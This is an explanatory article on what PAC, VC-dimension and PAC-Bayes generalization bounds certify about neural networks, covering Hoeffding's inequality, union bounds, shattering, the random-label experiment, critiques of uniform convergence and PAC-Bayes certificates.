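# What PAC, VC and PAC-Bayes Generalization Bounds Certify About Neural Networks

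## What a generalization bound states

A generalization bound is a theorem that gives an upper limit on how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data. A model here is any rule that a computer has fitted to examples, such as a junk mail filter or a network that labels photographs. Models usually do better on the examples they were fitted to than on new ones. Generalization bounds come from statistical learning theory, a field that draws on statistics and computer science.

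People concerned with AI safety ask what these theorems cover because a proved limit on a system's errors would be useful before anyone relies on the system, especially in conditions too dangerous to test. Whether a bound can provide such a limit depends on which quantity it bounds.

### Loss, risk and sampling

A neural network is a function with many adjustable settings, called parameters. For example, a network might take a photograph and output "cat" or "no cat". A training procedure adjusts the parameters until most of the network's outputs on a set of labelled photographs are correct.

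A *loss* is a number that measures how bad a single prediction is. For the cat classifier, the natural choice is the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Other tasks need other losses. In *Understanding Machine Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) give the example of predicting a baby's birth weight from ultrasound measurements, where the squared difference between predicted and actual weight makes more sense than counting wrong predictions.

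The theory represents the source of the photographs as a probability distribution D over pairs of a photograph and its label. The bounds below hold for any D, so nobody has to know it. The *true risk* of a classifier f, written R(f), is its average loss over D. Under the 0–1 loss, this is the probability that f mislabels a random photograph from D. The *empirical risk*, R̂(f), is the average loss on a particular sample. For example, if f mislabels 300 photographs out of 10,000, its empirical risk under the 0–1 loss is 3 percent. Computing R(f) requires knowing D, so a generalization bound uses R̂(f), which anyone with the sample can compute, to put a limit on R(f).

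That step needs an assumption about how the sample was drawn, usually that the examples are *independent and identically distributed* (i.i.d.), meaning that each is drawn separately from the same distribution D. Photographs picked at random from a large archive fit this assumption well, but consecutive frames of one video do not. In *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, Langford (2005) calls independent draws from D the "only unverifiable assumption" in his model and warns that all his results are only as good as this assumption.

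### One fixed classifier and fresh photographs

Suppose that training has ended and f will not change again. Someone now draws n new labelled photographs from D, none of which played any part in training, and counts the errors. How far below the true risk can the observed error rate fall by luck? Hoeffding's inequality, which the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, gives an answer for any loss between 0 and 1:

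P[ R(f) − R̂(f) ≥ ε ] ≤ exp(−2nε²)

The left side is the probability that the observed error is lower than the true error by ε or more. This probability shrinks exponentially as the sample grows.

To prove the bound, let S be the total amount by which the n losses fall short of their expected values, and let λ be any positive number. By Markov's inequality (a non-negative quantity rarely exceeds a large multiple of its average), the probability that S is at least nε is at most the average of exp(λS) divided by exp(λnε). Because the photographs are independent, the average of exp(λS) splits into a product of n factors, one for each photograph. Hoeffding's lemma shows that each factor is at most exp(λ²/8), so the probability is at most exp(nλ²/8 − λnε). This is smallest when λ = 4ε, where it equals exp(−2nε²). The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025)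 stresses that the splitting step is not valid without independence.

In practice one chooses an acceptable probability of failure, δ, and solves for ε. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

This is the *held-out test bound*, and 1 − δ is its *confidence level*. With 10,000 photographs and 95 percent confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is about 3.0. The square root is √(3.0 / 20,000), or about 0.012. True error therefore exceeds observed error by at most about 1.2 percentage points, and the classifier with 3 percent observed error gets a *certificate* of 4.2 percent. A certificate is the number that a bound yields for one model and sample. The formula does not depend on the size of the network, so a rule with three parameters and a network with a billion get the same margin.

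Extra confidence costs little. At 99.9 percent the margin is still only 1.9 points. Precision is expensive, though, since halving the margin takes four times as many photographs, and a margin of a tenth of a point would take about 1.5 million. (Some authors, among them Nagarajan (2021), in *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, write ln(2/δ) instead of ln(1/δ). That is the constant for a guarantee in both directions, and it turns 1.2 points into 1.4.)

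Hoeffding's inequality also gives a rather loose limit when errors are rare. Under the 0–1 loss, the number of errors follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads from a biased coin, and Langford recommends computing the limit directly from that distribution. For 300 errors in 10,000 examples, the exact limit is about 3.3 percent, compared with 4.2 percent from Hoeffding's inequality. For no errors, it is 0.03 percent, compared with 1.2 percent. He contrasts this method with the common practice of reporting the error rate plus or minus two standard deviations, which gives a classifier with no test errors an interval of zero width, even though 10,000 correct predictions do not prove that it can never fail.

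The simple inequality is still used. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs* (2026) applies it to the outputs of large language models and shows that a bound that accounts for the observed variance can be looser than the simple one on moderately sized samples.

### What the confidence level refers to

The 95 percent describes the draw of the sample, not how the classifier will behave. The true risk of f is fixed but unknown, while the 10,000 photographs the testers drew could have been different. If 1,000 laboratories each drew their own sample and computed a certificate for the same f, on average at least 950 of the certificates would be correct. The rest, up to about 50, would lie below the true risk because those laboratories drew unusually easy samples, and none of them could tell this from its own data. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David accordingly describe δ as the probability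 of getting a nonrepresentative sample.

The bound is usually written with R(f) alone on the left, which makes R(f) look like the uncertain quantity, although the only random quantity is R̂(f), on the right. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* points this out but still uses the customary form, as most of the literature does.

The certificate's 4.2 percent figure applies to future photographs. If the sample was not one of the misleading ones, the network has at most a 4.2 percent chance of mislabeling a new photograph from D.

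### A classifier chosen with the same data

The held-out test bound works well, but it requires examples that can't be used for training. Langford notes that when examples are scarce, holding some back can badly damage the classifier trained on the rest. Nagarajan objects that the bound explains nothing, because it accounts for good performance on new data by pointing to good performance on other new data. A bound computed from the training sample alone would leave every example available for training and might offer an explanation.

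The same formula can give a very wrong result if it is applied to the training error. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David describe a predictor that memorizes its training data, and their example can be adapted to cat photographs. Suppose that half of the photographs in D show a cat and that no photograph ever appears twice. A classifier that stores its 10,000 training photographs with their labels, and answers "no cat" to everything else, makes no errors in training. The formula would put its true error at 1.2 percent or less, but its true error is 50 percent.

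Hoeffding's inequality applies to a classifier fixed before the sample is drawn. For each such classifier, it guarantees a probability of at most δ of drawing a misleading sample, meaning one on which the observed error is far below the true error. As Nagarajan explains, the inequality does not identify the misleading samples, and they may differ from one classifier to the next. A training procedure picks its classifier after seeing the sample, so it may always pick one for which that sample is misleading, as the memorizing procedure does.

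Memorization is an extreme case, but choosing a classifier by its score on the sample is enough to invalidate the bound. Suppose 1,000 classifiers label the same 100 photographs by coin toss, so that each has a true error rate of 50 percent. Hoeffding's margin at 95 percent confidence is now 12 points, so the bound fails for any classifier that makes 37 errors or fewer. Each classifier has about a 0.6 percent chance of doing so, which means around six of the thousand should, and the bound will almost certainly be false for the best performer. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) illustrates the same effect with a cartoon about jelly beans and acne, in which testing enough colours produces a statistically significant link for one of them.

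The repair uses the *union bound*, the elementary fact that the probability of at least one of several events is no more than the sum of their probabilities. Write down a list of M classifiers before the sample arrives, and apply Hoeffding's inequality to each with failure probability δ/M. The chance that the limit fails for any classifier on the list is then at most M times δ/M, which is δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, for every classifier on the list at once,

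R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + √( (ln M + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) )

This is the *finite-class bound*. The list is the *hypothesis class*, the set of predictors that the learning method could output. Since the inequality holds for all of them simultaneously, it holds for whichever one the training procedure selects, however it selects it. For the coin-tossers, the margin widens from 12 points to 22, and it is very unlikely that any of the thousand will exceed it.

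Choosing among M candidates widens the margin modestly, because M enters only through its logarithm. With 10,000 photographs, the margin is 2.2 points for a thousand candidates and 2.9 for a million. Statisticians call dividing δ by M the Bonferroni correction. *The Price of Choice in Selective Prediction* (2026) compares it with other methods for auditing models that may decline to answer.

The same reasoning covers a test set that developers use to choose between finished models, as long as they listed the models beforehand, which they often don't. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues observe that analysts propose new hypotheses and tune parameters after seeing earlier results on the same data. In that case, neither formula above applies as it stands. Reusing a test set may do less harm in practice than this suggests. *Model Similarity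 Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) reports that newer models that did better on a much-used test set also did better on a newly collected one. This supports the old test set's ranking of models, but it is weaker evidence about how much the old scores understate their errors.

A finite class can still be too large for the bound to be useful. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David mention the class of all predictors that a C++ program of at most 10⁹ bits (125 megabytes) can implement. For this class, M is around 2 to the power 10⁹, so ln M is about 690 million. With 10,000 photographs the margin is 186, or 18,600 percentage points, although an error rate cannot exceed 100 percent. Reducing the margin to 10 percentage points would take about 35 billion photographs. A bound is *vacuous* when it is no better than what random guessing, or the range of the loss, already guarantees. For the cat classifier,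 any bound of 50 percent or more on the error rate is vacuous. Much of the theory of generalization in neural networks is a search for a smaller quantity to replace ln M.

### The five parts of a certificate

More elaborate bounds arrive at their numbers differently, and some of them apply to a randomized predictor, but the form of the result stays the same. It always has five parts. For the cat classifier and the held-out test they are:

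- a predictor: the network f, with the parameters it had when the test began
- a loss: the 0–1 loss
- a distribution: D, the source of the 10,000 photographs
- a confidence level: 95 percent, over the draw of those photographs
- a number: 4.2 percent

Together, they certify only that, with 95 percent confidence over the draw of the sample, the average 0–1 loss of f over D is at most 4.2 percent. Retraining the network produces a different predictor, which needs its own certificate. The 0–1 loss counts missed cats and false alarms equally, so an owner who minds missed cats far more learns little from it. Because the bound limits only the average, it can hold for a classifier whose errors are spread evenly across all photographs or for one that mislabels every black cat and almost nothing else.

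## PAC learning and VC dimension, and why their bounds fail for large networks

The finite-class bound grows with the number of classifiers that training could have produced. If a network's parameters can be any real numbers, there are infinitely many such classifiers and the bound is infinite. VC theory, which Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis developed from the 1960s on, avoids this by counting only the different ways the classifiers can label a finite sample. It also determines which hypothesis classes are PAC-learnable, a notion that computer scientists introduced in the 1980s.

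### PAC learning

PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, treated learning as a computational task and asked which concepts a machine could learn from examples in a polynomial number of steps. Textbooks now often define only the statistical part, without the limit on running time. A hypothesis class H is *PAC learnable* if there are a learning algorithm and a function n(ε, δ) such that, given at least n(ε, δ) i.i.d. examples from a distribution D, the algorithm has probability at least 1 − δ of outputting a classifier f with R(f) ≤ ε. The same algorithm and function must work for every ε and δ between 0 and 1 and every D whose labels some classifier in H predicts perfectly.

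In "probably approximately correct", "probably" refers to the confidence parameter δ and "approximately" to the accuracy parameter ε. If no classifier in H is perfect, a weaker definition, *agnostic* PAC learning, requires only that R(f) be within ε of the lowest true risk in H.

For example, suppose that H contains 1,000 classifiers, one of them perfect, and that the algorithm outputs any classifier with no errors on the sample. A classifier whose true error exceeds ε labels all n examples correctly with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is less than exp(−εn). By the union bound, the probability that at least one such classifier has no errors on the sample is at most 1,000 · exp(−εn). For ε = δ = 0.05, 199 examples are enough to bring this bound below δ.

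The guarantee holds for any distribution D, provided that the training examples are drawn from the same D used to measure the error. It therefore applies to someone who trains and tests on daytime photographs, or who trains and tests on photographs taken at night, but not to someone who trains on daytime photographs and tests on nighttime ones.

### Shattering and VC dimension

A classifier that gives each of n photographs one of two labels produces one of 2ⁿ possible patterns. H *shatters* those photographs if, for every pattern, H contains a classifier that produces it. The *VC dimension* of H is the size of the largest set of photographs that H shatters.

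Consider classifiers that draw a straight line through the plane and label the points on one side "cat" and those on the other "no cat". Their VC dimension is 3, because they can produce all eight labelings of three points at the corners of a triangle, but there is no set of four points for which they can produce every labeling. With three points, a line can separate any one corner from the other two or leave all three on the same side, and either side can be the "cat" side. With four points, there are three cases. If the points are the corners of a convex quadrilateral, no line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other pair. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the others, no line separates it from those three. If three of the points lie on a straight line, no line separates the middle one from its neighbours.

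Linear classifiers of inputs with d coordinates have VC dimension d + 1, which is also the number of parameters they need. But the VC dimension and the number of parameters can differ. For example, the classifiers that output "cat" when sin(θx) is positive have one parameter, θ, and infinite VC dimension.

The *growth function* m(n) is the largest number of patterns that H can produce on any n inputs. For lines it is 8 on three points, but only 14 of the possible 16 on four. *Sauer's lemma* limits how fast it can grow once n passes the VC dimension d:

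m(n) ≤ C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d) ≤ nᵈ + 1

C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of n. For ten points, the lemma implies that lines can produce at most 176 of the 1,024 patterns.

The proof is by induction. Let B(n, d) be the largest possible number of patterns on n points that shatter no d + 1 of them. Removing the last point leaves at most B(n − 1, d) different shorter patterns. Some of these come from two full patterns that differ only in the label of the last point. If these doubled patterns shattered d points, the full patterns would shatter those d points and the last one, so there are at most B(n − 1, d − 1) doubled patterns. The number of full patterns equals the number of shorter patterns plus the number of doubled ones, so B(n, d) ≤ B(n − 1, d) + B(n − 1, d − 1). This is the rule that generates Pascal's triangle, and it leads to the sum in the lemma.

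### The ghost sample

The true risk depends on all the photographs in D, so counting patterns on the training sample is not enough. The proof addresses this by introducing a *ghost sample*, a hypothetical second set of n examples from D. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* gives the full argument.

Suppose some f in H is misleading, meaning that its true risk exceeds its training error by at least ε. The ghost sample was not used to choose f, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to the error of f on that sample. Unless n is very small, this ghost error is no more than ε/2 below the true risk with probability at least 1/2. When that happens, the ghost error exceeds the training error by at least ε/2. The probability that H contains a misleading classifier is therefore at most twice the probability that some classifier in H has errors on the two samples that differ by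 at least ε/2.

Drawing one sample and then the other is equivalent to drawing 2n examples together and dividing them at random into two halves. Once the 2n examples and one pattern of labels are fixed, the errors are fixed too, and only their division between the halves is random. A version of Hoeffding's inequality for drawing without replacement shows that a gap of at least ε/2 between the halves' error rates has probability at most exp(−nε²/8).

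On these 2n examples, H can produce at most m(2n) patterns, however many classifiers it contains. The union bound over the patterns, with the factor of two from the ghost sample, gives a probability of at most 2m(2n) · exp(−nε²/8). Setting this equal to δ, solving for ε and applying Sauer's lemma gives the *VC bound*. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every f in H,

R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + √( 8 ln( 2((2n)ᵈ + 1) / δ ) / n )

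(There is one technical gap. When H is uncountable, the event that some classifier shows a large gap may not have a well-defined probability. Gupta (2026), in *Null Measurability at the Symmetrization Interface in VC Learning*, proves that a weaker condition than recent work had imposed is enough to close it, and formalizes the main results in Lean 4, a language for computer-checked proofs.)

For lines in the plane and 10,000 examples, the margin at 95 percent confidence is about 16 percentage points, compared with 1.2 for the held-out test bound. The constants are crude, and other versions of the proof improve them. But for any finite d, the margin shrinks to zero for all classifiers in H at once as n grows, which is called *uniform convergence*. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) sets out the classical result that uniform convergence holds for every distribution exactly when the VC dimension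 is finite. The same condition determines whether picking the classifier with the fewest training errors is a reliable way to learn.

A VC dimension of 2n or more also prevents any bound that holds for every D from guaranteeing a small error with n examples. Suppose that H shatters a set of 2n photographs, that D picks among them uniformly, and that their labels were fixed in advance by fair coin tosses. A sample of size n leaves at least half of the photographs unseen, and an algorithm can only guess their labels, so its expected error is at least 25 percent, even though some classifier in H labels every photograph correctly.

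### The numbers for neural networks

Many modern networks use *rectified linear units* (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network computes a piecewise linear function. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) proves that the largest VC dimension such a network can have with W parameters and L layers lies between c·W·L·log(W/L) and C·W·L·log W, where c and C are constants.

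A network's VC dimension can be well above its number of parameters, and it rises with depth. The proof of the lower bound constructs a network that stores many labels in the binary digits of a single parameter and reads them out with its later layers. For example, the proof's formulas give a 53-layer network with a million parameters that shatters about 10 million inputs.

That network is contrived, but a much simpler one can fit any labels on any n inputs with d coordinates. It is a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d parameters, described in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016). For images of 784 pixels, a million parameters are enough to fit any labels on almost 500,000 images.

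A million parameters, each a 32-bit number, allow at most 2 to the power 32 million different networks, so ln M is about 22.2 million. With 60,000 training examples, as in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the margin in the finite-class bound is √(22.2 million / 120,000), or about 13.6, so the bound is vacuous. Reducing the margin to 1 would take about 11 million examples.

The VC bound is no better. If a class shatters 120,000 images, its growth function takes the largest possible value, 2^120,000, and the margin is about 3.3. The VC dimension would have to be under about 640 for the margin to fall below 1 with 60,000 examples.

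An upper limit of 13.6 (1,360 percent) or 3.3 on an error rate holds for every classifier, good or bad, so it is not evidence that such a network will do badly on new images. Large networks often have a low error rate on new examples. The limits are so high because they have to cover every distribution, including the one with coin-toss labels. The labels on cat photographs are presumably not random, but the VC bound cannot take this into account.

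### The random-label experiment

In 2016, Zhang and colleagues tested whether the networks people train in practice are simpler than the worst case. They used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small colour training photographs in ten categories. They replaced every training label with a random one and trained standard networks with the same settings they used for the true labels. Since the new labels had nothing to do with the images, it was natural to expect training to stall.

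It did not. The table gives their results, in percent, for networks trained without data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) or weight decay (a penalty on large parameters). All four networks reached 100 percent training accuracy on the true labels.

| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
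| Small Inception | 1.6 million | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| AlexNet | 1.4 million | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Three hidden layers | 1.7 million | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| One hidden layer | 1.2 million | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer than training on true labels. The networks also fitted images made of random noise. On ImageNet, with about a million images and 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network reached 95.20 percent training accuracy on random labels.

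Any bound that depends only on the hypothesis class, the number of examples and the training error gives Inception the same limit for true labels as for random labels. The true error with random labels is about 90 percent, so a correct limit must be at least that high for both, and better constants cannot lower it further. With true labels, the measured error was only about 14 percent.

The experiment also comes close to measuring *Rademacher complexity*, an alternative to VC dimension defined by how well the best classifier in a class can fit random labels on a given sample. *Statistical Learning Theory* notes that bounds based on Rademacher complexity are usually much sharper than VC bounds because they depend on the distribution of inputs. But if a class can fit random labels perfectly, its Rademacher complexity is at its maximum, and the bound is again vacuous.

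The other standard explanation was explicit *regularization*, which uses techniques such as weight decay to push training towards simpler solutions. On the true labels, data augmentation and weight decay together raised Inception's test accuracy from 85.75 to 89.05 percent, so most of the accuracy was there without them. With regularizers on, the ImageNet network still fitted about 90 percent of the random labels. AlexNet was an exception, since it failed to fit random labels on CIFAR-10 when trained with weight decay.

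The puzzle is still open. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) concludes that the learning algorithm generalizes well even though it does not have a simple model class.

### Whether uniform convergence can explain the results

After 2016, many researchers tried to shrink the hypothesis class to the networks that training produces. Networks usually learn by *stochastic gradient descent*, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on small batches of examples. If the parameters stay near their starting values, a bound could count only the networks near that starting point. Several bounds therefore replaced the number of parameters with measures of how large the parameters are or how far they moved during training.

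Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested how these bounds change as the training set grows. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST, one example at a time, until 99 percent of the training examples were classified correctly by a fixed margin. The test error fell with the number of examples n roughly as n to the power −0.43. The weights' distance from their initial values grew, and two prominent bounds grew with it, at least as fast as n to the power 0.68. Doubling the data therefore cuts the error by about a quarter but raises the bounds by at least about 60 percent. A bound that rises as test error falls is a poor explanation of why the network generalizes, though the bounds behaved better with larger batches.

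They then constructed a case where the method fails for every choice of class. Each input has a few useful coordinates, which determine the label, and a very large number D of coordinates that contain only noise. They trained a linear classifier with one gradient step on the training set. Its score for an input is the sum of a useful part and a noise part, and the classifier is right when the score has the correct sign.

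With the chosen scales, the useful part adds about 4 to the score in the correct direction for every input. For a training example, the noise part adds about 32 more, because the classifier has fitted that example's noise. A new example's noise is unrelated to the training data and adds almost nothing if D is large enough, so the score is about 4 and the label is right. If we reverse the sign of all the noise in the training set, the scores become about 4 − 32 = −28, and the same classifier gets every example wrong.

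Uniform convergence fails because the reversed set is as likely a draw from D as the original. The method may discard a fraction δ of possible samples, but it has to discard the same ones for every classifier, so the reversed set remains for most classifiers. Such a classifier has a true error of at most some tiny ε but an error of 100 percent on a sample that was not discarded, so the bound cannot be smaller than 1 − ε. This holds even if the class contains only the classifiers that training produces, all of which have a true error of at most ε.

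Nagarajan and Kolter saw the same effect in an experiment with a neural network. They trained a two-layer ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units to tell apart points on two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1. Its test error fell steadily as the training set grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 points. But when they moved each training point straight across to the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network misclassified all of the moved points. They conjecture that deep networks in general learn boundaries that are simple on a large scale but have many tiny distortions around the training points.

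Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge limits to their result. It concerns two-sided bounds, which limit how far the sample error can be above or below the true risk, whereas a certificate only has to rule out a sample error far below the true risk. They reply that existing techniques are in effect two-sided, and they extend their argument to PAC-Bayes bounds, which put a probability distribution over predictors. They also leave open the possibility that uniform convergence might work for networks trained with explicit regularization.

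The result is also consistent with the classical theorem that learnability requires uniform convergence. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) explains that the theorem is about learning in general, whereas the failure is for a particular algorithm on a particular distribution.

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy replied directly with *In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (2019). They accept that uniform convergence fails for the trained predictor, and apply it instead to a *surrogate*, a similar predictor that fits the training data less exactly. The gap between the trained predictor's true and empirical risk then splits into three parts: the difference in true risk between the two predictors, the surrogate's own gap, and the difference in their empirical risks. Uniform convergence bounds the surrogate's gap, and other arguments bound the two differences. For instance, in linear regression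 with more parameters than examples, their surrogate is the predictor that the same method would have produced from noiseless labels.

This seems a good answer to the claim that uniform convergence plays no part in explaining generalization. It is less useful for certifying a network, because nobody with a real data set has the noise-free labels.

### Work since 2025

The classical bounds remain uninformative for large networks. *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026) still describes uniform-convergence bounds based on VC dimension, Rademacher complexity or the size of the parameters as vacuous at practical scale. One alternative is *algorithmic stability*, which measures how much the output of training changes when one training example changes. According to *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* (2026), the usual stability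 bounds can also be vacuous for networks that fit their training data exactly.

Some new bounds avoid the VC dimension but require other conditions. Bapu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Architecture independent generalization bounds for overparametrized deep ReLU networks*, prove a bound that does not depend on network size and report that it agrees with the true test error on MNIST to within 22 percent on average. However, the bound depends on the geometry of the test set as well as the training set, so it is not a certificate from training data alone. Their explicit construction of networks with zero training loss also works only when the number of examples does not exceed the input dimension, which for MNIST would mean at most 784 of the 60,000 images. *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (2025) derives a lower bound on accuracy from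 a network's expressive ability, provided the network and the sample are both large enough. It also proves that for some distributions the number of examples needed exceeds the size of the network needed to represent those distributions.

Researchers also disagree about where good generalization comes from. Most attribute it to gradient descent, which may favour simple solutions among all those that fit the data. Others credit the architecture, arguing that most parameter settings that fit the data might generalize well. One test is "guess and check", which draws parameters at random until a network fits the training set. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) describes two conflicting sets of experiments, one in which guessing generalized as well as gradient descent and one in which it did worse. The answer affects whether a sharper bound has to account for the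 training algorithm or could simply measure what fraction of the parameter settings that fit the data generalize well.

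## PAC-Bayes bounds and the first informative numbers for neural networks

The VC bound adds the same margin to the training error of every classifier in a class, whereas PAC-Bayes bounds let the margin vary between classifiers. For example, the finite-class bound gives each of M classifiers an equal share, δ/M, of the acceptable probability of failure, but the union bound only requires the shares to add up to δ. If we assign each classifier f a probability P(f) before seeing the sample and give f the share δ·P(f), then ln(1/P(f)) replaces ln M in the margin. With a million classifiers, ln M is 13.8, but the new term is only 0.7 for a classifier with a probability of one half.

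There are too many networks with real-valued parameters for each to have a positive probability, so PAC-Bayes theory certifies a probability distribution over networks instead of a single network. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) traces the field to a paper by John Shawe-Taylor and Robert Williamson and to the first PAC-Bayes bounds, which David McAllester proved in the late 1990s.

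### The theorem

The *prior* P is a distribution over networks, fixed before seeing the data. The *posterior* Q is a distribution over networks that can be chosen afterwards in any way. The *KL divergence* KL(Q‖P) measures how far Q is from P. It is the average of ln(q/p) over networks drawn from Q, where q and p are the network's probability densities under Q and P.

If P is uniform over a list of M classifiers and Q puts all its probability on one of them, the KL divergence is ln M. If Q is uniform over half of the list, the divergence is ln 2, or about 0.7, however long the list is. The penalty therefore depends on how concentrated Q is relative to P. For two Gaussian distributions with the same variance σ² in every parameter, the KL divergence is the squared distance between their centres divided by 2σ².

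Let R(Q) and R̂(Q) be the true and empirical risk averaged over networks drawn from Q. For any loss between 0 and 1 and n ≥ 8 examples, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample, every Q satisfies

kl( R̂(Q) ‖ R(Q) ) ≤ ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / n

The small kl is the KL divergence between two biased coins: kl(a‖b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)). To obtain a certificate, one computes the right side and then finds the largest R(Q) that satisfies the inequality, which takes a computer no time. A simpler but looser version follows from the fact that kl(a‖b) is at least 2(a − b)²:

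R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n) )

This is the finite-class bound with the KL divergence in place of ln M, plus a small extra term. Apart from its constants, it is the bound in McAllester (1999), *PAC-Bayesian Model Averaging*.

Even in the best case, the certificate cannot reach zero. Suppose Q makes no errors on 60,000 training examples and equals P, so the KL divergence is also zero. At 95 percent confidence, ln(2√60,000/0.05) is about 9.2, and dividing by 60,000 gives 0.000153. Since kl(0‖b) is −ln(1 − b), the certificate is about 0.015 percent, or one error in 6,500 predictions. (The simpler version would give 0.9 percent.) No prior or training method can lower this value, so with 60,000 examples the theorem can't rule out an error that happens once in 10,000 predictions.

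If a posterior makes no training errors, the PAC-Bayes bound on its error is 50 percent when the KL divergence is about 41,600 nats (units based on natural logarithms). The corresponding term in the finite-class bound is 22.2 million nats for a network with a million 32-bit parameters.

### Why the theorem holds

Let φ(f) = n · kl(R̂(f)‖R(f)), which is large when the network f's error on the sample is far from its true error. The proof bounds the average of φ under Q using P, which is easier to handle because it does not depend on the sample.

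The link between the two distributions is the *change-of-measure inequality*, which holds for any function φ:

E_Q[φ] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln E_P[exp(φ)]

Here E_Q and E_P are averages over networks drawn from Q and from P. The inequality follows from writing the average under P as an average under Q, with each network's contribution multiplied by p/q. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so ln E_P[exp(φ)] is at least the average under Q of φ − ln(q/p), which equals E_Q[φ] − KL(Q‖P).

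The next step is to bound the average of exp(φ) over all possible samples for one fixed network. Under the 0–1 loss, the network's number of errors k follows a binomial distribution, so this average is a sum of n + 1 terms, one for each k. The true risk cancels out of each term, leaving the probability that a coin with bias k/n lands heads exactly k times in n tosses. No term exceeds 1, so the sum is at most n + 1. *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem* (Maurer, 2004) reduced this bound to 2√n.

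Because P does not depend on the sample, we can swap the order of averaging over networks and samples, so the average of E_P[exp(φ)] over samples is also at most 2√n. By Markov's inequality, E_P[exp(φ)] is at most 2√n/δ with probability at least 1 − δ. For any such sample, the change-of-measure inequality shows that E_Q[φ] is at most KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ) for every Q. Since kl is convex, kl(R̂(Q)‖R(Q)) is at most E_Q[φ]/n, which gives the theorem.

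Whether a sample is misleading depends here only on P, so a training procedure can try any number of posteriors on the same sample without weakening the guarantee.

### What the prior may depend on

The exchange of averages fails if the prior depends on the sample. If someone chose P after training and put all its probability on a classifier that had memorized the 10,000 training photographs, then Q = P would have no training errors and no KL penalty. The formula would give an error bound below 0.1 percent for a classifier with a true error of 50 percent.

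If the prior is a bad guess and gives very little probability to the networks that turn out to work, the KL divergence is large and the certificate is loose, but it is still correct with the stated confidence. McAllester's original motivation for the theory, in *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems* (1999), was to find algorithms that could use an informative prior and still have guarantees for every i.i.d. source of data.

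In Bayesian statistics, by contrast, the prior and the data together determine the posterior, and the conclusions depend on the prior and the assumed model being reasonable. PAC-Bayes allows any Q, and the Bayesian posterior can be a poor choice. Zhu, Ohannessian and Srebro (2026), in *Overfitting and Generalizing with (PAC) Bayesian Prediction in Noisy Binary Classification*, study a rule that picks Q by weighing training error against λ times the KL divergence. With λ = 1, the rule produces a form of Bayesian posterior. By their formula, even when some distribution close to the prior has an error of 10 percent, this posterior can have an error of nearly 28 percent with unlimited data, because it fits noise in the labels. Letting λ grow roughly as the square root of the sample size removes the problem. The PAC-Bayes theorem holds for both posteriors, but it gives a higher error bound for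 the overfitted one.

### A predictor that redraws its parameters

The certificate bounds R(Q), the risk of a *randomized predictor*. For each new photograph, this predictor draws a new set of parameters from Q and runs the resulting network. Deployed networks use the same parameters for every input, so the theorem does not cover them directly.

Individual networks drawn from Q can have a high true error even when the average over Q is low. If R(Q) is 2 percent, as many as a fifth of the networks could have a true error of 10 percent. The theorem gives no guarantee for the network at the centre of Q, which is usually the one closest to what ordinary training produces. In experiments, that network tends to do better on test data than the randomized predictor.

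Putting all of Q's probability on one network f removes the randomness, but it makes the KL divergence infinite if the prior is Gaussian. If the prior covers a countable list, the KL divergence is ln(1/P(f)), as *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) notes. This is the penalty from the start of this section, and it leads to compression bounds when P(f) depends on the length of f's description. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) uses this approach to certify language models that assess other models' outputs.

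Another option is to draw one network from Q and keep it. *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification* (2007) proves a bound for this case, but the bound has two failure probabilities, one for the draw of the sample and one for the draw of the network. An unlucky draw of parameters can invalidate the certificate even if the sample was representative.

A bound can also cover the trained network itself if small changes to its parameters barely affect its outputs. Yi, Jin and colleagues (2026) set out the standard conditions in *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds*. With probability at least one half, random noise added to the parameters must change every output by less than γ/4 on every allowed input. The bound then replaces the training error with a *margin loss*, which counts an example as wrong unless the correct label's score exceeds every other score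 by more than γ. In the versions they compare, the penalty also grows by a factor of about 1.4.

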